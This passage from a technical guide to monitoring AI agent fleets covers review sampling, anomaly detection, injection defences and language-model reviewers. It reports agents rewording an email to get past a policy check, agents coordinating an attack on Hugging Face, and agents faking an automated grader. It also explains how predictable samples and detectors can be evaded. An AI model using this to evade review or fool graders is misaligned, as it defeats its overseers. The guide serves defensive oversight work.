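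Adding a long random value to each text before hashing it prevents this, provided the company stores that value with the content and not in the log. An investigator with access to both the log and the stored content can still verify the text. Once the company deletes the content and the random value, an outsider can no longer test guesses against the hash, but the company can no longer use the hash to check the recipient's copy either. It has to decide before deletion whether it may still need that check.

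## Choosing which runs people read

The illustrative company now keeps a protected record of all 2,000 daily runs, but its four reviewers can still read only 25 of them. Review sampling is the method for choosing those 25. Choosing at random lets the company estimate how often its agents cause harm, but reviewers will seldom find a harmful run this way if harm is rare. Choosing mainly runs that look risky finds more harmful ones if the company has judged the risks correctly, but the company then learns less about the other runs.

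### The chance of reading a harmful run

Let p be the prevalence, the share of all runs that are harmful. A run drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose two of the 2,000 daily runs are harmful, so p is 0.001. With 25 runs read, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^25, or 2.5%. On about 39 days out of 40, the reviewers will read no harmful run at all. To find how many runs they need for a 95% chance, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

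n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The answer is 2,995 runs, or 120 days of reading. By then the agents will have completed 240 harmful runs, of which the reviewers will have read about three. The numbers improve quickly as harm becomes more common:

| Harmful runs | Prevalence | Chance that 25 runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Days of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One every five days | 0.01% | 0.25% | 29,956 | 1,199 |
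| 2 a day | 0.1% | 2.5% | 2,995 | 120 |
| 20 a day | 1% | 22% | 299 | 12 |
| 100 a day | 5% | 72% | 59 | 3 |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognise only a share s, then p × s replaces p in the formula. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) does this calculation for transcripts of agents taking standard tests. To rule out a flaw in 5% or more of the transcripts, a reader who recognises every flaw must read 59 without finding one. A reader who recognises 80% of flaws needs about 75, and one who recognises half needs 119. At the illustrative company, 80% recognition would raise the number of runs to read from 2,995 to 3,744, or 150 days of reading.

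Mohl and colleagues assumed the 80% for planning rather than measuring it. Research on how people read agent records suggests that it could be optimistic. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites three user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In another study it cites, software engineers became less attentive as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output, though only four people took part.

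### What a clean sample rules out

Reviewers who read n runs and find no harm can still calculate an upper bound on its prevalence, p. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n runs would have only a 5% chance of showing no harm. At that value, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to put an upper bound on the rate of side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but it is already close at 25, where it gives 12% compared with the exact bound of 11.3%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

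A clean day is therefore consistent with up to about 226 harmful runs among the 2,000. After 30 clean days and 750 runs read, the bound falls to 0.4%, or eight harmful runs a day. After a clean year it is 0.033%, or about two every three days. However, the bound on the total number of harmful runs that may have gone unread is about 240 for both the month and the year, because the reviewers read one run in 80 throughout and 3 × 80 is 240.

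If reviewers find no harmful runs in a year's sample, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 3,000 was harmful, provided the reviewers recognise harm when they read it. The company still can't rule out that an agent leaked a customer's data. If exactly one of a day's 2,000 runs is harmful, reviewers would have to read 1,900 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The bound also applies only to the period sampled. If the company changes the model on 1 July, finding no harmful runs in June's sample is weak evidence about July.

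The opposite mistake is to treat the upper bound as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. A year in which reviewers find no harmful runs is compatible with any number of them from zero to 240.

Reading randomly chosen runs works much better for common faults than for rare ones. If 2% of runs give customers wrong information, a month's sample of 750 would put the rate between about 1% and 3%. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 15,350 runs, or 614 days of reading.

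### Reading more of the risky runs

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily runs contain an irreversible action, such as making a payment or deleting a database. The company could read 20 of those and only 5 of the other 1,900.

If both harmful runs are among the risky 100, the chance of reading at least one rises from 2.5% to 36%:

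1 − (80/100 × 79/99) = 0.36

If both are among the other 1,900, it falls to 0.5%:

1 − (1,895/1,900 × 1,894/1,899) = 0.005

With one in each group, the chance is 20%.

The risky group contains 5% of all runs. If it also contains 5% of the harmful ones, oversampling it will find as many harmful runs on average as a simple random sample would, and if it contains more than 5%, oversampling will find more. The company therefore only needs to know that irreversible actions are more likely than average to be harmful, even if it doesn't know where most of the harm is.

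If the company read 25 risky runs and no ordinary ones, the 36% would rise only to 44%, and the company would learn nothing about 95% of its agents' work. The five ordinary runs mainly help the company check its idea of what is risky. In the email case, an employee had approved the message that disclosed private data, so a company that regarded approved emails as safe would have put that run in the ordinary group.

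Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations suggest more groups to sample in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). These include runs of different lengths, runs that hit tool errors or came close to a step limit, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. The researchers also recommend oversampling categories that are rare but critical, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. As with the rules for keeping content, the company should define its groups with fields that the gateway sets.

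### Turning unequal samples into one rate

Suppose one of the 20 risky runs is harmful and the other 24 of the 25 runs read are clean. That gives a rate of 4%, which is much too high an estimate for the whole fleet because the reviewers deliberately read far more of the risky group than of the rest. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a statistics course page, describes the same bias in a job-openings survey that favours large firms.

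Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced the standard correction. Each find counts as one divided by the probability that the sample would include that run:

estimated harmful runs = Σ (y_i ÷ π_i)

Here y_i is 1 if run i is harmful and 0 if not, and π_i is the probability that run i is sampled. For a risky run, π_i is 20/100, so each harmful run found counts as five. For an ordinary run, π_i is 5/1,900, so each counts as 380. In a simple random sample of 25, each would count as 80. The only harmful run found was a risky one, so the estimate is five harmful runs that day, or 0.25% of all runs.

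On average over many days, the estimate is correct wherever the harm lies. If both harmful runs are always in the ordinary group, the company will estimate zero on 99.5% of days and usually 380 on the others, which averages out at two a day. But no single day's estimate will be anywhere near two. The table shows the standard deviation of the daily estimate, a measure of how far it typically strays from the true figure:

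| Sample | Where the two harmful runs are | Chance of reading at least one | Standard deviation of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 at random | Anywhere | 2.5% | 12.6 runs |
| 20 risky, 5 ordinary | Both in the risky group | 36% | 2.8 runs |
| 20 risky, 5 ordinary | One in each | 20% | 19.6 runs |
| 20 risky, 5 ordinary | Both in the ordinary group | 0.5% | 27.5 runs |

So the same design can make the estimate more than four times as precise as simple random sampling, or less than half as precise. One harmful run in the ordinary group is enough to eliminate the advantage.

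The usual formula for the interval around the estimate is also unreliable with so few finds. For one find among the ordinary runs, Penn State's formula gives 380 plus or minus about 780, which includes negative numbers of harmful runs. If the reviewers find nothing, every y_i is zero and so is the estimated variance, so the formula implies certainty that no run was harmful. An exact interval for each group is better. One find in five gives a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 1,360 harmful runs among the 1,900, which reflects the uncertainty but is too wide to base a decision on.

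If reviewers find no harmful runs, they can apply the rule of three to each group separately. After 30 days without finding one, they have read 600 risky runs and 150 ordinary ones. The upper bounds on the rate of harmful runs are 0.5% for the risky group, or one every two days, and 2% for the ordinary group, or 38 a day. A simple random sample of the same size would have given an upper bound of eight a day for the whole fleet. Sampling the risky group more heavily gives the company much stronger evidence about irreversible actions but weaker evidence about everything else, so its report should give both figures.

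### Events, runs and linked groups

The company also has to decide whether to sample whole runs or individual events. Instead of reading the 25 runs, which contain 3,750 events, reviewers could read 3,750 events drawn at random from the day's 300,000. If a harmful run has ten events that would each reveal the harm, the random draw of events has a 12% chance of including at least one of them, compared with a 1.25% chance that a draw of whole runs includes that run.

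Few events look suspicious on their own. In the email run, the delivery record R5 looks routine unless the reviewer also reads R2, R3 and R4. As a compromise, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the context around a moment of interest, such as the five turns before and after it. That would be enough for the short email run, but in a longer run it may miss a malicious document that the agent read 80 events earlier.

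If the company draws whole runs, it should not count their events as separate evidence. All 150 events in a run share the same instructions, model version and documents, so if one is faulty, others are more likely to be. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of events per run and ρ is the correlation between events in the same run. With 150 events per run and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 15.9, so the 3,750 events carry about as much information as 236 independent ones. Someone who ignored this correlation and applied the rule of three to 3,750 clean events would report that fewer than 0.08% of events were harmful. But the reviewers picked only 25 runs at random, so up to 11% of all runs could still contain harm.

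In *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), experts checked labels for 3,487 steps from 313 runs, about 11 per run. If the correlation between steps in the same run were 0.1, those steps would provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. Runs can also be related because they involve the same task. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) drew a batch of 32 customer-service runs that covered 26 tasks, 16 of which had appeared in earlier batches. Repeated tasks don't bias a random sample of one day's runs, but they matter if the company wants to know how its agents will handle new tasks.

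Sampling runs individually is the wrong way to look for harm that agents commit together. In the earlier illustration, 20 runs each sent part of a customer file to the same outside address. A random sample of 25 runs has only a 2.5% chance of including at least two of them.

The company can improve on this by following links between runs. A reviewer who reads one of the 20 runs looks up every other run that wrote to the same address, used the same memory file or belonged to the same parent task. The reviewer can then find the group if the sample includes at least one of the 20, which happens on 22% of days. Large groups are more likely to enter the sample than small ones, so any estimate has to weight each group by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. A group of 20, with its 22% chance, counts as about 4.5 groups. Reading all 20 runs would take most of a day's capacity, so the reviewers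 should start with the short records.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a message board, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Random samples were useful once the investigators knew what to look for. For example, they used a sample of 100 messages to check how complete their transcripts were. In another sample, nine of 30 runs (30%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 49%) had received assignments that originated with one coordinating agent. This is good evidence that the coordinator's influence was widespread, but nobody could have worked out what the agents were planning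 from the rate alone.

### A draw that nobody can predict and an auditor can repeat

All the probabilities so far hold only if harmful runs are as likely to enter the sample as harmless ones in the same group. This condition fails if the agent, or someone steering it, can tell which runs people will read. If reviewers always take the first 25 runs of the morning, they will miss any harm done in the afternoon. METR found that agents in the July attack studied what they expected an automated grader to read and developed ways to fake it. The staff who run the agents may also have reasons to want certain runs left unread.

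An auditor, on the other hand, needs to confirm that the company really drew its 25 runs at random and did not quietly replace an awkward one. A ranking by hash can satisfy both needs. The software joins a random value, called the seed, to each run's identifier and hashes the result:

rank_i = H(seed ‖ run identifier_i)

It then sorts the runs in each group by this value and takes the first 20 risky runs and the first five ordinary ones. Nobody can predict the order without the seed, but anyone who has the seed and the list of runs can reproduce the draw in seconds.

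*Harness-Bench* (2026) used this method to choose agent runs for detailed study. It ranked runs within each stratum by a hash with a fixed seed, and recorded each run's stratum and probability of inclusion, which are needed for weighting. A fixed seed is fine for research on finished runs, but in a working fleet, anyone who learned the seed could predict each day's sample as soon as the run identifiers existed.

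The company should first close the day's list of runs and send its auditor a signed checkpoint of the log. The auditor should supply a new seed only after receiving the checkpoint. If the company chose the seed after seeing the list, it could try several and keep a draw it liked. It would need only 1.3 attempts on average to get a draw that left out 20 particular runs. The gateway should assign the run identifiers so that an agent cannot choose its own.

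Repeating a hash ranking on a different list of runs can produce a different sample, so the original list has to be kept as well. *Canonical Procedural Actions* selected its first 32 runs by a recorded hash procedure. Its records from that time give a pool of 416 runs, but a later division of the data has 436 outside the sealed test set, and the paper states that the relationship between the two has not been re-established. The company can avoid this problem by storing the list, each run's group and the seed with the reviewers' findings.

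### How financial auditors sample

Financial auditors have long used samples to test whether a company follows its own rules. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. When auditors test a control, such as the approval of payments, they usually use attribute sampling, which means recording whether the company applied the control to each sampled item.

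The auditor first sets a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they could still rely on the control as planned. The standard suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests also provide assurance. In its example with a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%, and the sample is almost the same size as the 59 transcripts that Mohl and colleagues calculated. If there are two or more failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. The example doesn't cover a single failure, but the exact upper bound would then be 7.7%, which is above the tolerable rate.

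Population size hardly affects sample size unless the population is very small, so 60 items would be enough for 2,000 payments or two million. The illustrative company could read 60 runs in under three days, but a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting up to 100 harmful runs a day. Financial auditors can accept such a rate because a failed control is often harmless. The PCAOB points out that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. A harmful run is already the damage that controls are supposed to prevent, so the company needs a far lower tolerable rate and a far larger sample. The auditors' small samples are better suited to testing safeguards, such as whether employees actually read the emails they approve.

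Several other parts of the standard carry over well:

| Practice in AS 2315 | Equivalent for agent runs |
| --- | --- |
| Examine every item for which sampling risk is not justified, and keep these items out of the sample | Read every run that moves more than a set amount of money |
| Project the results of each group separately, then add them up | Weight risky and ordinary finds differently |
| Ordinarily count an item as a failure if its documents are missing | Count a run with a lost transcript as a breach and do not draw a replacement |
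| Look for omitted transactions in a source that would include them | Draw emails from the mail gateway's log and trace them back to runs |

If reviewers replace runs whose transcripts are missing or won't open with readable ones, the sample will under-represent runs whose records an agent or an administrator may have damaged.

Auditors also separate sampling risk, the chance that a sample differs from the population, from nonsampling risk, which includes missing a problem in a document they have read. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That seems too optimistic for agent transcripts, given the studies of how people read them. The company could test its reviewers by mixing runs with known faults into their daily 25 and counting how many they notice.

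The PCAOB allows auditors to select every hundredth item from a random starting point. This is safe for invoices, which can't change in response to the pattern, but not for agent runs. If the illustrative company read every 80th run, anyone who learned that it had read run 37 would know that runs 117 and 197 were next.

The standard also advises auditors to consider the cause of each failure as well as the number of failures, and to treat an intentional irregularity as more serious than an error. If a reviewer finds that an agent deliberately reworded an email to get past a policy check, the company can still count the run as five or 380 in its estimate. But it is more urgent to search all runs from that day and previous days, using the query described earlier for emails delivered after a block.

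## Finding unusual runs with rules and statistics

The query for emails delivered after a block can check all 2,000 of the illustrative company's daily runs in seconds, whereas its reviewers read only 25 of them. Without using a language model, software can search for patterns the company has listed as dangerous, or it can learn what the agents normally do and flag runs that differ.

### Rules for one event and for a sequence

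A single-event rule matches one record, such as a payment above £10,000 or a command that deletes a folder. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) writes such rules as conditions on the type of action and on text patterns in its arguments, and uses them to select which actions a language model examines. In five harmful test runs, the rules did not select the action that revealed the harm. These actions were a software upgrade, a Python call missing from the keyword list, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks, which the log recorded as element numbers without the text of the button or link.

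A sequence rule matches events in a certain order. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that no external network call may follow access to a class of data unless the agent has sanitised the data in between. For customer records at the illustrative company, the query could look like this:

```
SELECT r.run_id, r.event_id, s.event_id
FROM events r
JOIN events s
  ON  s.run_id = r.run_id
  AND s.seq    > r.seq
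WHERE r.data_class  = 'customer'
  AND r.action      = 'read'
  AND s.destination = 'external'
  AND s.result      = 'delivered'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events c
    WHERE c.run_id = r.run_id
      AND c.action = 'redact'
      AND c.seq    > r.seq
      AND c.seq    < s.seq);
```

The gateway numbers each event in the `seq` field. For the email run, the query returns R1 and R5, because the agent read a customer record and then sent an email outside the company without redacting anything. The earlier query for unapproved emails returned nothing for this run.

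The rule also matches a lot of ordinary work. If 300 of the day's 400 external emails follow a customer lookup, the rule could return 300 runs, 12 times as many as the reviewers can read. The company could narrow it to emails sent to someone other than the customer who was looked up. That would still catch the email to the business partner but leave out replies to customers about their own accounts.

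Missing fields are a less obvious problem. If an event has no value for `destination`, the database treats the condition as neither true nor false and leaves the event out of the results, so the run looks compliant. The company needs a second query that lists runs with missing values and reports them as undecidable. The rule also checks each run separately, so it would miss customer data that an agent saved to its memory file in one run and sent in another.

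### Scoring a run by how improbable it is

Statistical detection starts by reducing each event to a type. The email run becomes "read, blocked, rewrite, approve, send, end". The software can then count how often each type occurs in a run, or model the order of the types. The simplest model of order is a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current one.

The software estimates these probabilities by counting steps in earlier runs. A step that never occurred would get a probability of zero, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models agent runs as Markov chains, adds one to every count. In the notation of this example:

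P(j | i) = (c_ij + 1) ÷ (c_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times type j followed type i, c_i is the number of times anything followed type i, and k is the number of possible next types, in this case six. Suppose the company has 10,000 earlier runs of its mail agent that it trusts:

| Step | Count | Probability | −ln P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| read → approve | 9,500 of 10,000 | 0.950 | 0.052 |
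| read → blocked | 400 of 10,000 | 0.040 | 3.217 |
| read → send | 0 of 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.211 |
| blocked → rewrite | 300 of 400 | 0.741 | 0.299 |
| rewrite → approve | 240 of 300 | 0.788 | 0.239 |
| approve → send | 9,700 of 9,740 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| send → end | 9,700 of 9,700 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

In the remaining cases, the run ended early. The score of a run is its negative log-likelihood, the sum of the last column over all its steps:

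score = −Σ ln P(e_t | e_{t−1})

A higher score means a less probable run. The usual run (read, approve, send, end) scores 0.06. The email run scores 3.76, and almost all of that comes from the block. A run that sends an email without approval scores 9.21.

The last step is to set a threshold. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) choose what share of trusted runs the monitor may flag, then set the threshold at the score which that share exceeds. If the company allows 1%, the threshold here is about 5. The unapproved email scores well above it, but the email run scores below it. The 100 trusted runs above the threshold ended after a rewrite or an approval without sending an email, which is unusual but harmless.

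A threshold of 3.7 would catch the email run, but it would also flag about 5.4% of runs, or 108 a day if the whole fleet behaved like the mail agent. It would catch the email run because of the earlier block rather than the disclosure. The model uses only event types, and the disclosure is in the text, so an email that disclosed the same data without first being blocked would score 0.06, like any other.

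The sum grows with every step, so a run can score as unusual just because it is long. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but can hide a single unusual step. In a run of 150 steps, one that scores 9.21 raises the average by only 0.06. Naagarajan and Streif instead score a run by its least normal step. Their main detector measures how far the language model's internal activations are from those in trusted runs, so a company that rents its model and sees only the logs can't use it.

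A Markov chain also bases the probability of the next event on the current event alone, so "approve → send" gets the same probability whether or not a policy check blocked an earlier draft. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* therefore tests whether a model that uses the last two events fits the runs better, though this requires estimating many more probabilities from the same data.

### From server logs to agent runs

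These methods come from server monitoring, where logs were mostly free text. Software first had to turn each line into a template by replacing the parts that vary, so that "deleted block 4417" and "deleted block 9023" became the same type of event. In 2009, Xu and colleagues counted templates in the logs of a distributed file system, HDFS, and looked for unusual combinations. *DeepLog*, by Du, Li and colleagues (2017), replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts the next template and flags an event if it is not among the most likely predictions. On the HDFS logs, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.96.

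Later researchers found that such scores depended heavily on the benchmarks. Le and Zhang showed in 2022 that results for deep-learning detectors changed considerably with the choice of training data, how log lines were grouped and the share of anomalies. Landauer and colleagues then examined the common public datasets and concluded that most anomalies did not depend on the order of events and that simple methods could detect them.

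Early work on agents has a similar weakness. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025), Pathak, Kumar and colleagues computed 16 features, such as token counts, duration and number of steps, for runs of a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant. A classifier trained on labelled runs was right 98% of the time for the stock-market assistant and 95% for the research-writing assistant. A method that learned only from normal runs was right 96% and 90% of the time.

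Pathak and colleagues labelled a run anomalous if it called any tool or agent more than once. The number of steps and tool calls then ranked among the most informative features, so the detectors had largely learned the labelling rule. Under that rule, almost every 150-event run in the illustrative fleet would be an anomaly. Most of the anomalies the detectors missed were short runs that took a wrong path without repeating anything. The paper also gives the total number of stock-market runs as 4,275, but its counts add up to 4,725.

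*MAADBench* avoids subjective labels by giving agents escape-room puzzles with known answers, so software can check every action. Its results are much less encouraging. It tested 25 detectors on 17,180 actions, about a fifth of them wrong, and reported AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random wrong action as more suspicious than a random correct one. Conventional detectors that used no labels did little better than guessing, which gives 0.5. The best detector trained only on normal actions reached 0.70, and the best one trained on labelled errors reached 0.88. Few companies have thousands of labelled errors from their own agents, so 0.70 is the more realistic figure for most of them. These scores also measure how well detectors find wrong moves in a puzzle, which are not the same as harmful acts.

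For detecting attacks, the content of tool calls matters more than their order. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. Detectors that received little more than tool names, response lengths and the links between calls reached an AUROC of 0.64. When the detectors also received embeddings, lists of numbers that a small language model computes to represent a text's meaning, the best reached 0.975.

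Zavrak also found that testing a detector on tasks from its training data, a common practice, exaggerates performance. The score without content rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because the detector recognised the tasks. Even when the training and test tasks were different, a detector may have learned partly to recognise one language model, because the attacked sessions all targeted that model while the normal ones came from eight.

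### TraceAegis and AgentArmor

Two systems check the structure of a run more closely, although both still use a language model for part of the work. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns from past tool calls which tools lead to which others. It arranges the tools in levels, with tools that can run in either order on the same level, and splits each run into short paths through the levels. A new run fails if it contains a path that never occurred before. Otherwise, a second check compares the run's content with conditions from earlier runs, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics. The prompts that Liu and colleagues published show that a language model makes this comparison, although Zavrak lists TraceAegis as needing no language model at detection time.

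The team built two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that files purchase requests, and collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs from each. Half of the abnormal runs followed a new path, and the other half followed a familiar path with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The baselines were language models judging the runs without TraceAegis. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis raised the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.84 to 0.93 for purchasing.

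The structural check did best. With each of five language models, TraceAegis caught all 150 purchasing runs that took new paths, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 that followed familiar paths with wrong content. The clinic figures for DeepSeek-V3 imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal runs. At that rate, the illustrative fleet would produce about 66 false alarms a day.

Liu and colleagues also tested the system on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent. The system caught 132 of 140 planted deviations, but they report no false-alarm rate for that test. All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, so a new path is suspicious, whereas new paths would be routine in a coding agent that plans each task from scratch.

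*AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checks where data goes, whether or not the path is familiar. It turns a run into a graph of prompts, tool calls, arguments and results, and labels each item's confidentiality and integrity (how far it can be trusted). It then applies two fixed rules: confidential data may not flow to a less confidential place, and untrusted input may not influence a trusted action. In the email case, the first rule could stop a customer record from reaching the partner even if the order of events looked normal.

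Wang and colleagues tested AgentArmor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. They compared it with seven other defences, including these three:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| SecAlign, which retrains the model | about 2% | 76% |
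| Progent, which restricts tools by task | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL, which runs tasks as controlled code | 0% | 48% |

Progent and CaMeL both stopped more attacks than AgentArmor, but AgentArmor interferes less with ordinary work. The paper nevertheless claims that AgentArmor outperforms every alternative except SecAlign. AgentArmor was weakest when a user told the agent to follow the instructions in a file and an attacker had written some of them, because the user's request made the file look trustworthy.

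The fixed rules account for little of the running time. AgentArmor took about 21 seconds, of which assigning and checking the labels took 1.1 seconds. Building the graph took most of the rest, because a language model has to infer which earlier text led to each tool call. If the model misses a link, the rules can't check it. A company could skip part of this inference if its event records already included what each step used.

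### When normal behaviour changes

All learned baselines assume that future harmless runs will resemble past ones. But Pathak and colleagues point out that an agent can take different paths with the same request, prompt and model. Even run length is an unreliable sign of failure. Naagarajan and Streif found that failing runs tended to be longer than successful ones for an airline-service agent, but slightly shorter for a retail agent.

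A planned change can trigger many alerts. Suppose the example company updates its prompt so that the mail agent looks up the recipient's address after each approval. "Approve → lookup" never occurred in the 10,000 earlier runs, so it adds about 9 to the score of every run that includes it, which puts them all over the threshold of 5. The company then has to suspend the detector or collect a new baseline at the time when it knows least about how the agent behaves.

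Changing the model changes the kinds of mistakes an agent makes as well as the paths it takes. In *MAADBench*, DeepSeek-R1 completed one type of observation step correctly 46% of the time, compared with at least 97% for the other four models. A change outside the agent can also make a detector less effective. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the language model that played the customer in their tests, the AUROC of a detector based on the conversation's text fell from 0.81 to 0.55. They conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration and regular rechecks.

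A new baseline can also make a new fault look normal. If the updated mail agent skips approval in 30% of runs and the company trains on those runs, the score of "read → send" falls from 9.21 to about 1.2. TraceAegis has the same weakness because new runs can add permitted relationships between tools but never remove one. The company should have people read a random sample of the new runs before it trusts them.

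### The case for fixed rules

A fixed rule such as "no external email without approval" does not drift in this way. It flags a skipped approval whether that happens once a year or in every third run. It returns the same result every time it runs on the same records, and an auditor can see which events matched and why. A score of 3.76 is hard to interpret without the 10,000 runs it is based on, so a company that relies on scores has to keep the training data, the model and the threshold for each period.

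A company can also apply new rules to past runs. If an investigator discovers a new kind of leak, the company can write a rule for it that afternoon and search six months of short records. A statistical detector can rescore old runs too, but the result depends on which period's behaviour it treats as normal.

Rules only catch actions that somebody thought to write a rule for. The five actions that Zhang and colleagues' gate skipped were ordinary operations, and rules that flagged every software upgrade or browser click would also flag much of the fleet's legitimate work. An attacker who knows the rules can also avoid them, for example by encoding a customer number so that a text pattern no longer matches it.

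For the illustrative company, rules work best for enforcing requirements it can state exactly, such as approvals, payment limits and permitted recipients. Anomaly scores are better suited to ranking the remaining runs for review than to deciding which ones broke a rule. The company could give five of its 25 daily review places to the highest-scoring runs. If reviewers find only abandoned tasks among those runs for a month, the company can return the five places to the random sample.

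## Using language models to read transcripts

A language-model reviewer can compare draft B, the email the partner received, with the customer record the agent had read to check whether the draft disclosed private data. Rules and statistics cannot establish that disclosure. Software can repeat the comparison for all 2,000 of the illustrative company's daily runs, but the company still needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong. Published error rates vary widely with what the reviewer is shown and what it is instructed to do.

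### From a transcript to a verdict

The guide by Dubois and colleagues describes a procedure for researchers who examine tests of AI agents, and most of it also applies to a company's own agents. The reviewer first needs the agent's task and the rule. In the email case, suppose the company adds rule P1, which forbids external emails that identify a customer to anyone but that customer. The instructions should define "identify", give examples of emails that break the rule and emails that don't, and supply facts missing from the transcript, such as which addresses belong to which customers. They should also state that the reviewer's job is to assess a finished transcript, and mark where the transcript begins and ends.

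Software then divides long transcripts into pieces, because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. A single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. But dividing a run can hide a breach. Suppose the company splits a 150-event run into five pieces of 30 events. If the agent reads a customer record at event 20 and sends the email at event 100, no piece contains both. The company can reduce this problem by including the short records of all the run's tool calls in every piece. For 20 tool calls, at half a kilobyte per record, this adds about 2,500 tokens to each piece.

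For the email run, the reviewer's answer could look like this (the run number and the quoted phrase are invented):

```
{
  "run_id":      "run-0412",
  "rule":        "P1, version 1",
  "explanation": "The agent read customer 8841's record, then
                  described that customer to a business partner.",
  "events":      ["R1", "R5"],
  "quote":       "our only dental client in Ashby",
  "verdict":     "breach"
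}
```

The model gives its explanation before its verdict, as Dubois and colleagues advise. This order makes the result easier to check and exposes confusing instructions.

The event identifiers let software check the verdict before a person sees it. The software can confirm that R1 and R5 belong to this run, that R1 returned the record of customer 8841, that R5 delivered an email to someone other than that customer, and that the quoted words appear in the email. Dubois and colleagues report that reviewers sometimes claim to have found content that is clearly not there, and these checks catch such claims without any human reading time. If the checks pass, a person only has to decide whether the quoted words identify the customer. Reading two events at 30 seconds each takes one minute, compared with 75 minutes for the whole run.

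A correct citation proves that a passage exists, but the passage may not show a breach of the rule. The reviewer may also have left out an event that excuses the email, such as a message in which the customer agreed to be named. The person should therefore see the run's approvals, refusals and customer messages along with the cited events. When the breach is a missing event, such as an approval that should have preceded an email, the reviewer has nothing to cite, and a query is more reliable.

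Software then combines the verdicts on separate pieces or actions into one verdict for the run. In the study of gate rules mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues flag a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. Under a fixed count like this, longer runs are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a reviewer wrongly calls 2% of harmless actions suspicious, independently of one another, a harmless run of eight actions has about a 0.04% chance of getting at least three such verdicts, while a harmless run of 150 actions has a 58% chance.

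A list of flagged runs can miss a pattern that is spread across several runs. If 20 runs each send a small part of a customer file to the same address, as in the earlier illustration, the reviewer may reasonably flag none of them. The company should therefore have the reviewer extract a few facts from every run, flagged or not, such as what kind of data was sent and to whom. A query can then group the runs by recipient, and a person can read the cited passages from the whole group together.

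### The Purdue test of selective review

Reviewing every action is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University use gate rules to select which actions a language model reviews. In their October 2026 study, a monitor checks each action against these rules before the agent carries it out. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 receives the task, the agent's most recent records and a description of the rule. The monitor can then block the action and stop the agent.

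The test used OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of 356 workplace tasks in which agents work with files, a browser and simulated colleagues, some of whom press the agents to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed 303 published runs by four models. They used 154 for development and kept 149 for the final test, 81 of them harmful and 68 harmless. No task in the test set appeared in the development set.

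The gate began with a single rule that selected any action able to change something or send information out. Over five rounds, a language model studied the missed harmful runs and the false alarms, then proposed new gate rules and new instructions for the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues accepted a proposal only if it raised this score:

J = TPR − FPR − λ × (C ÷ C₀)

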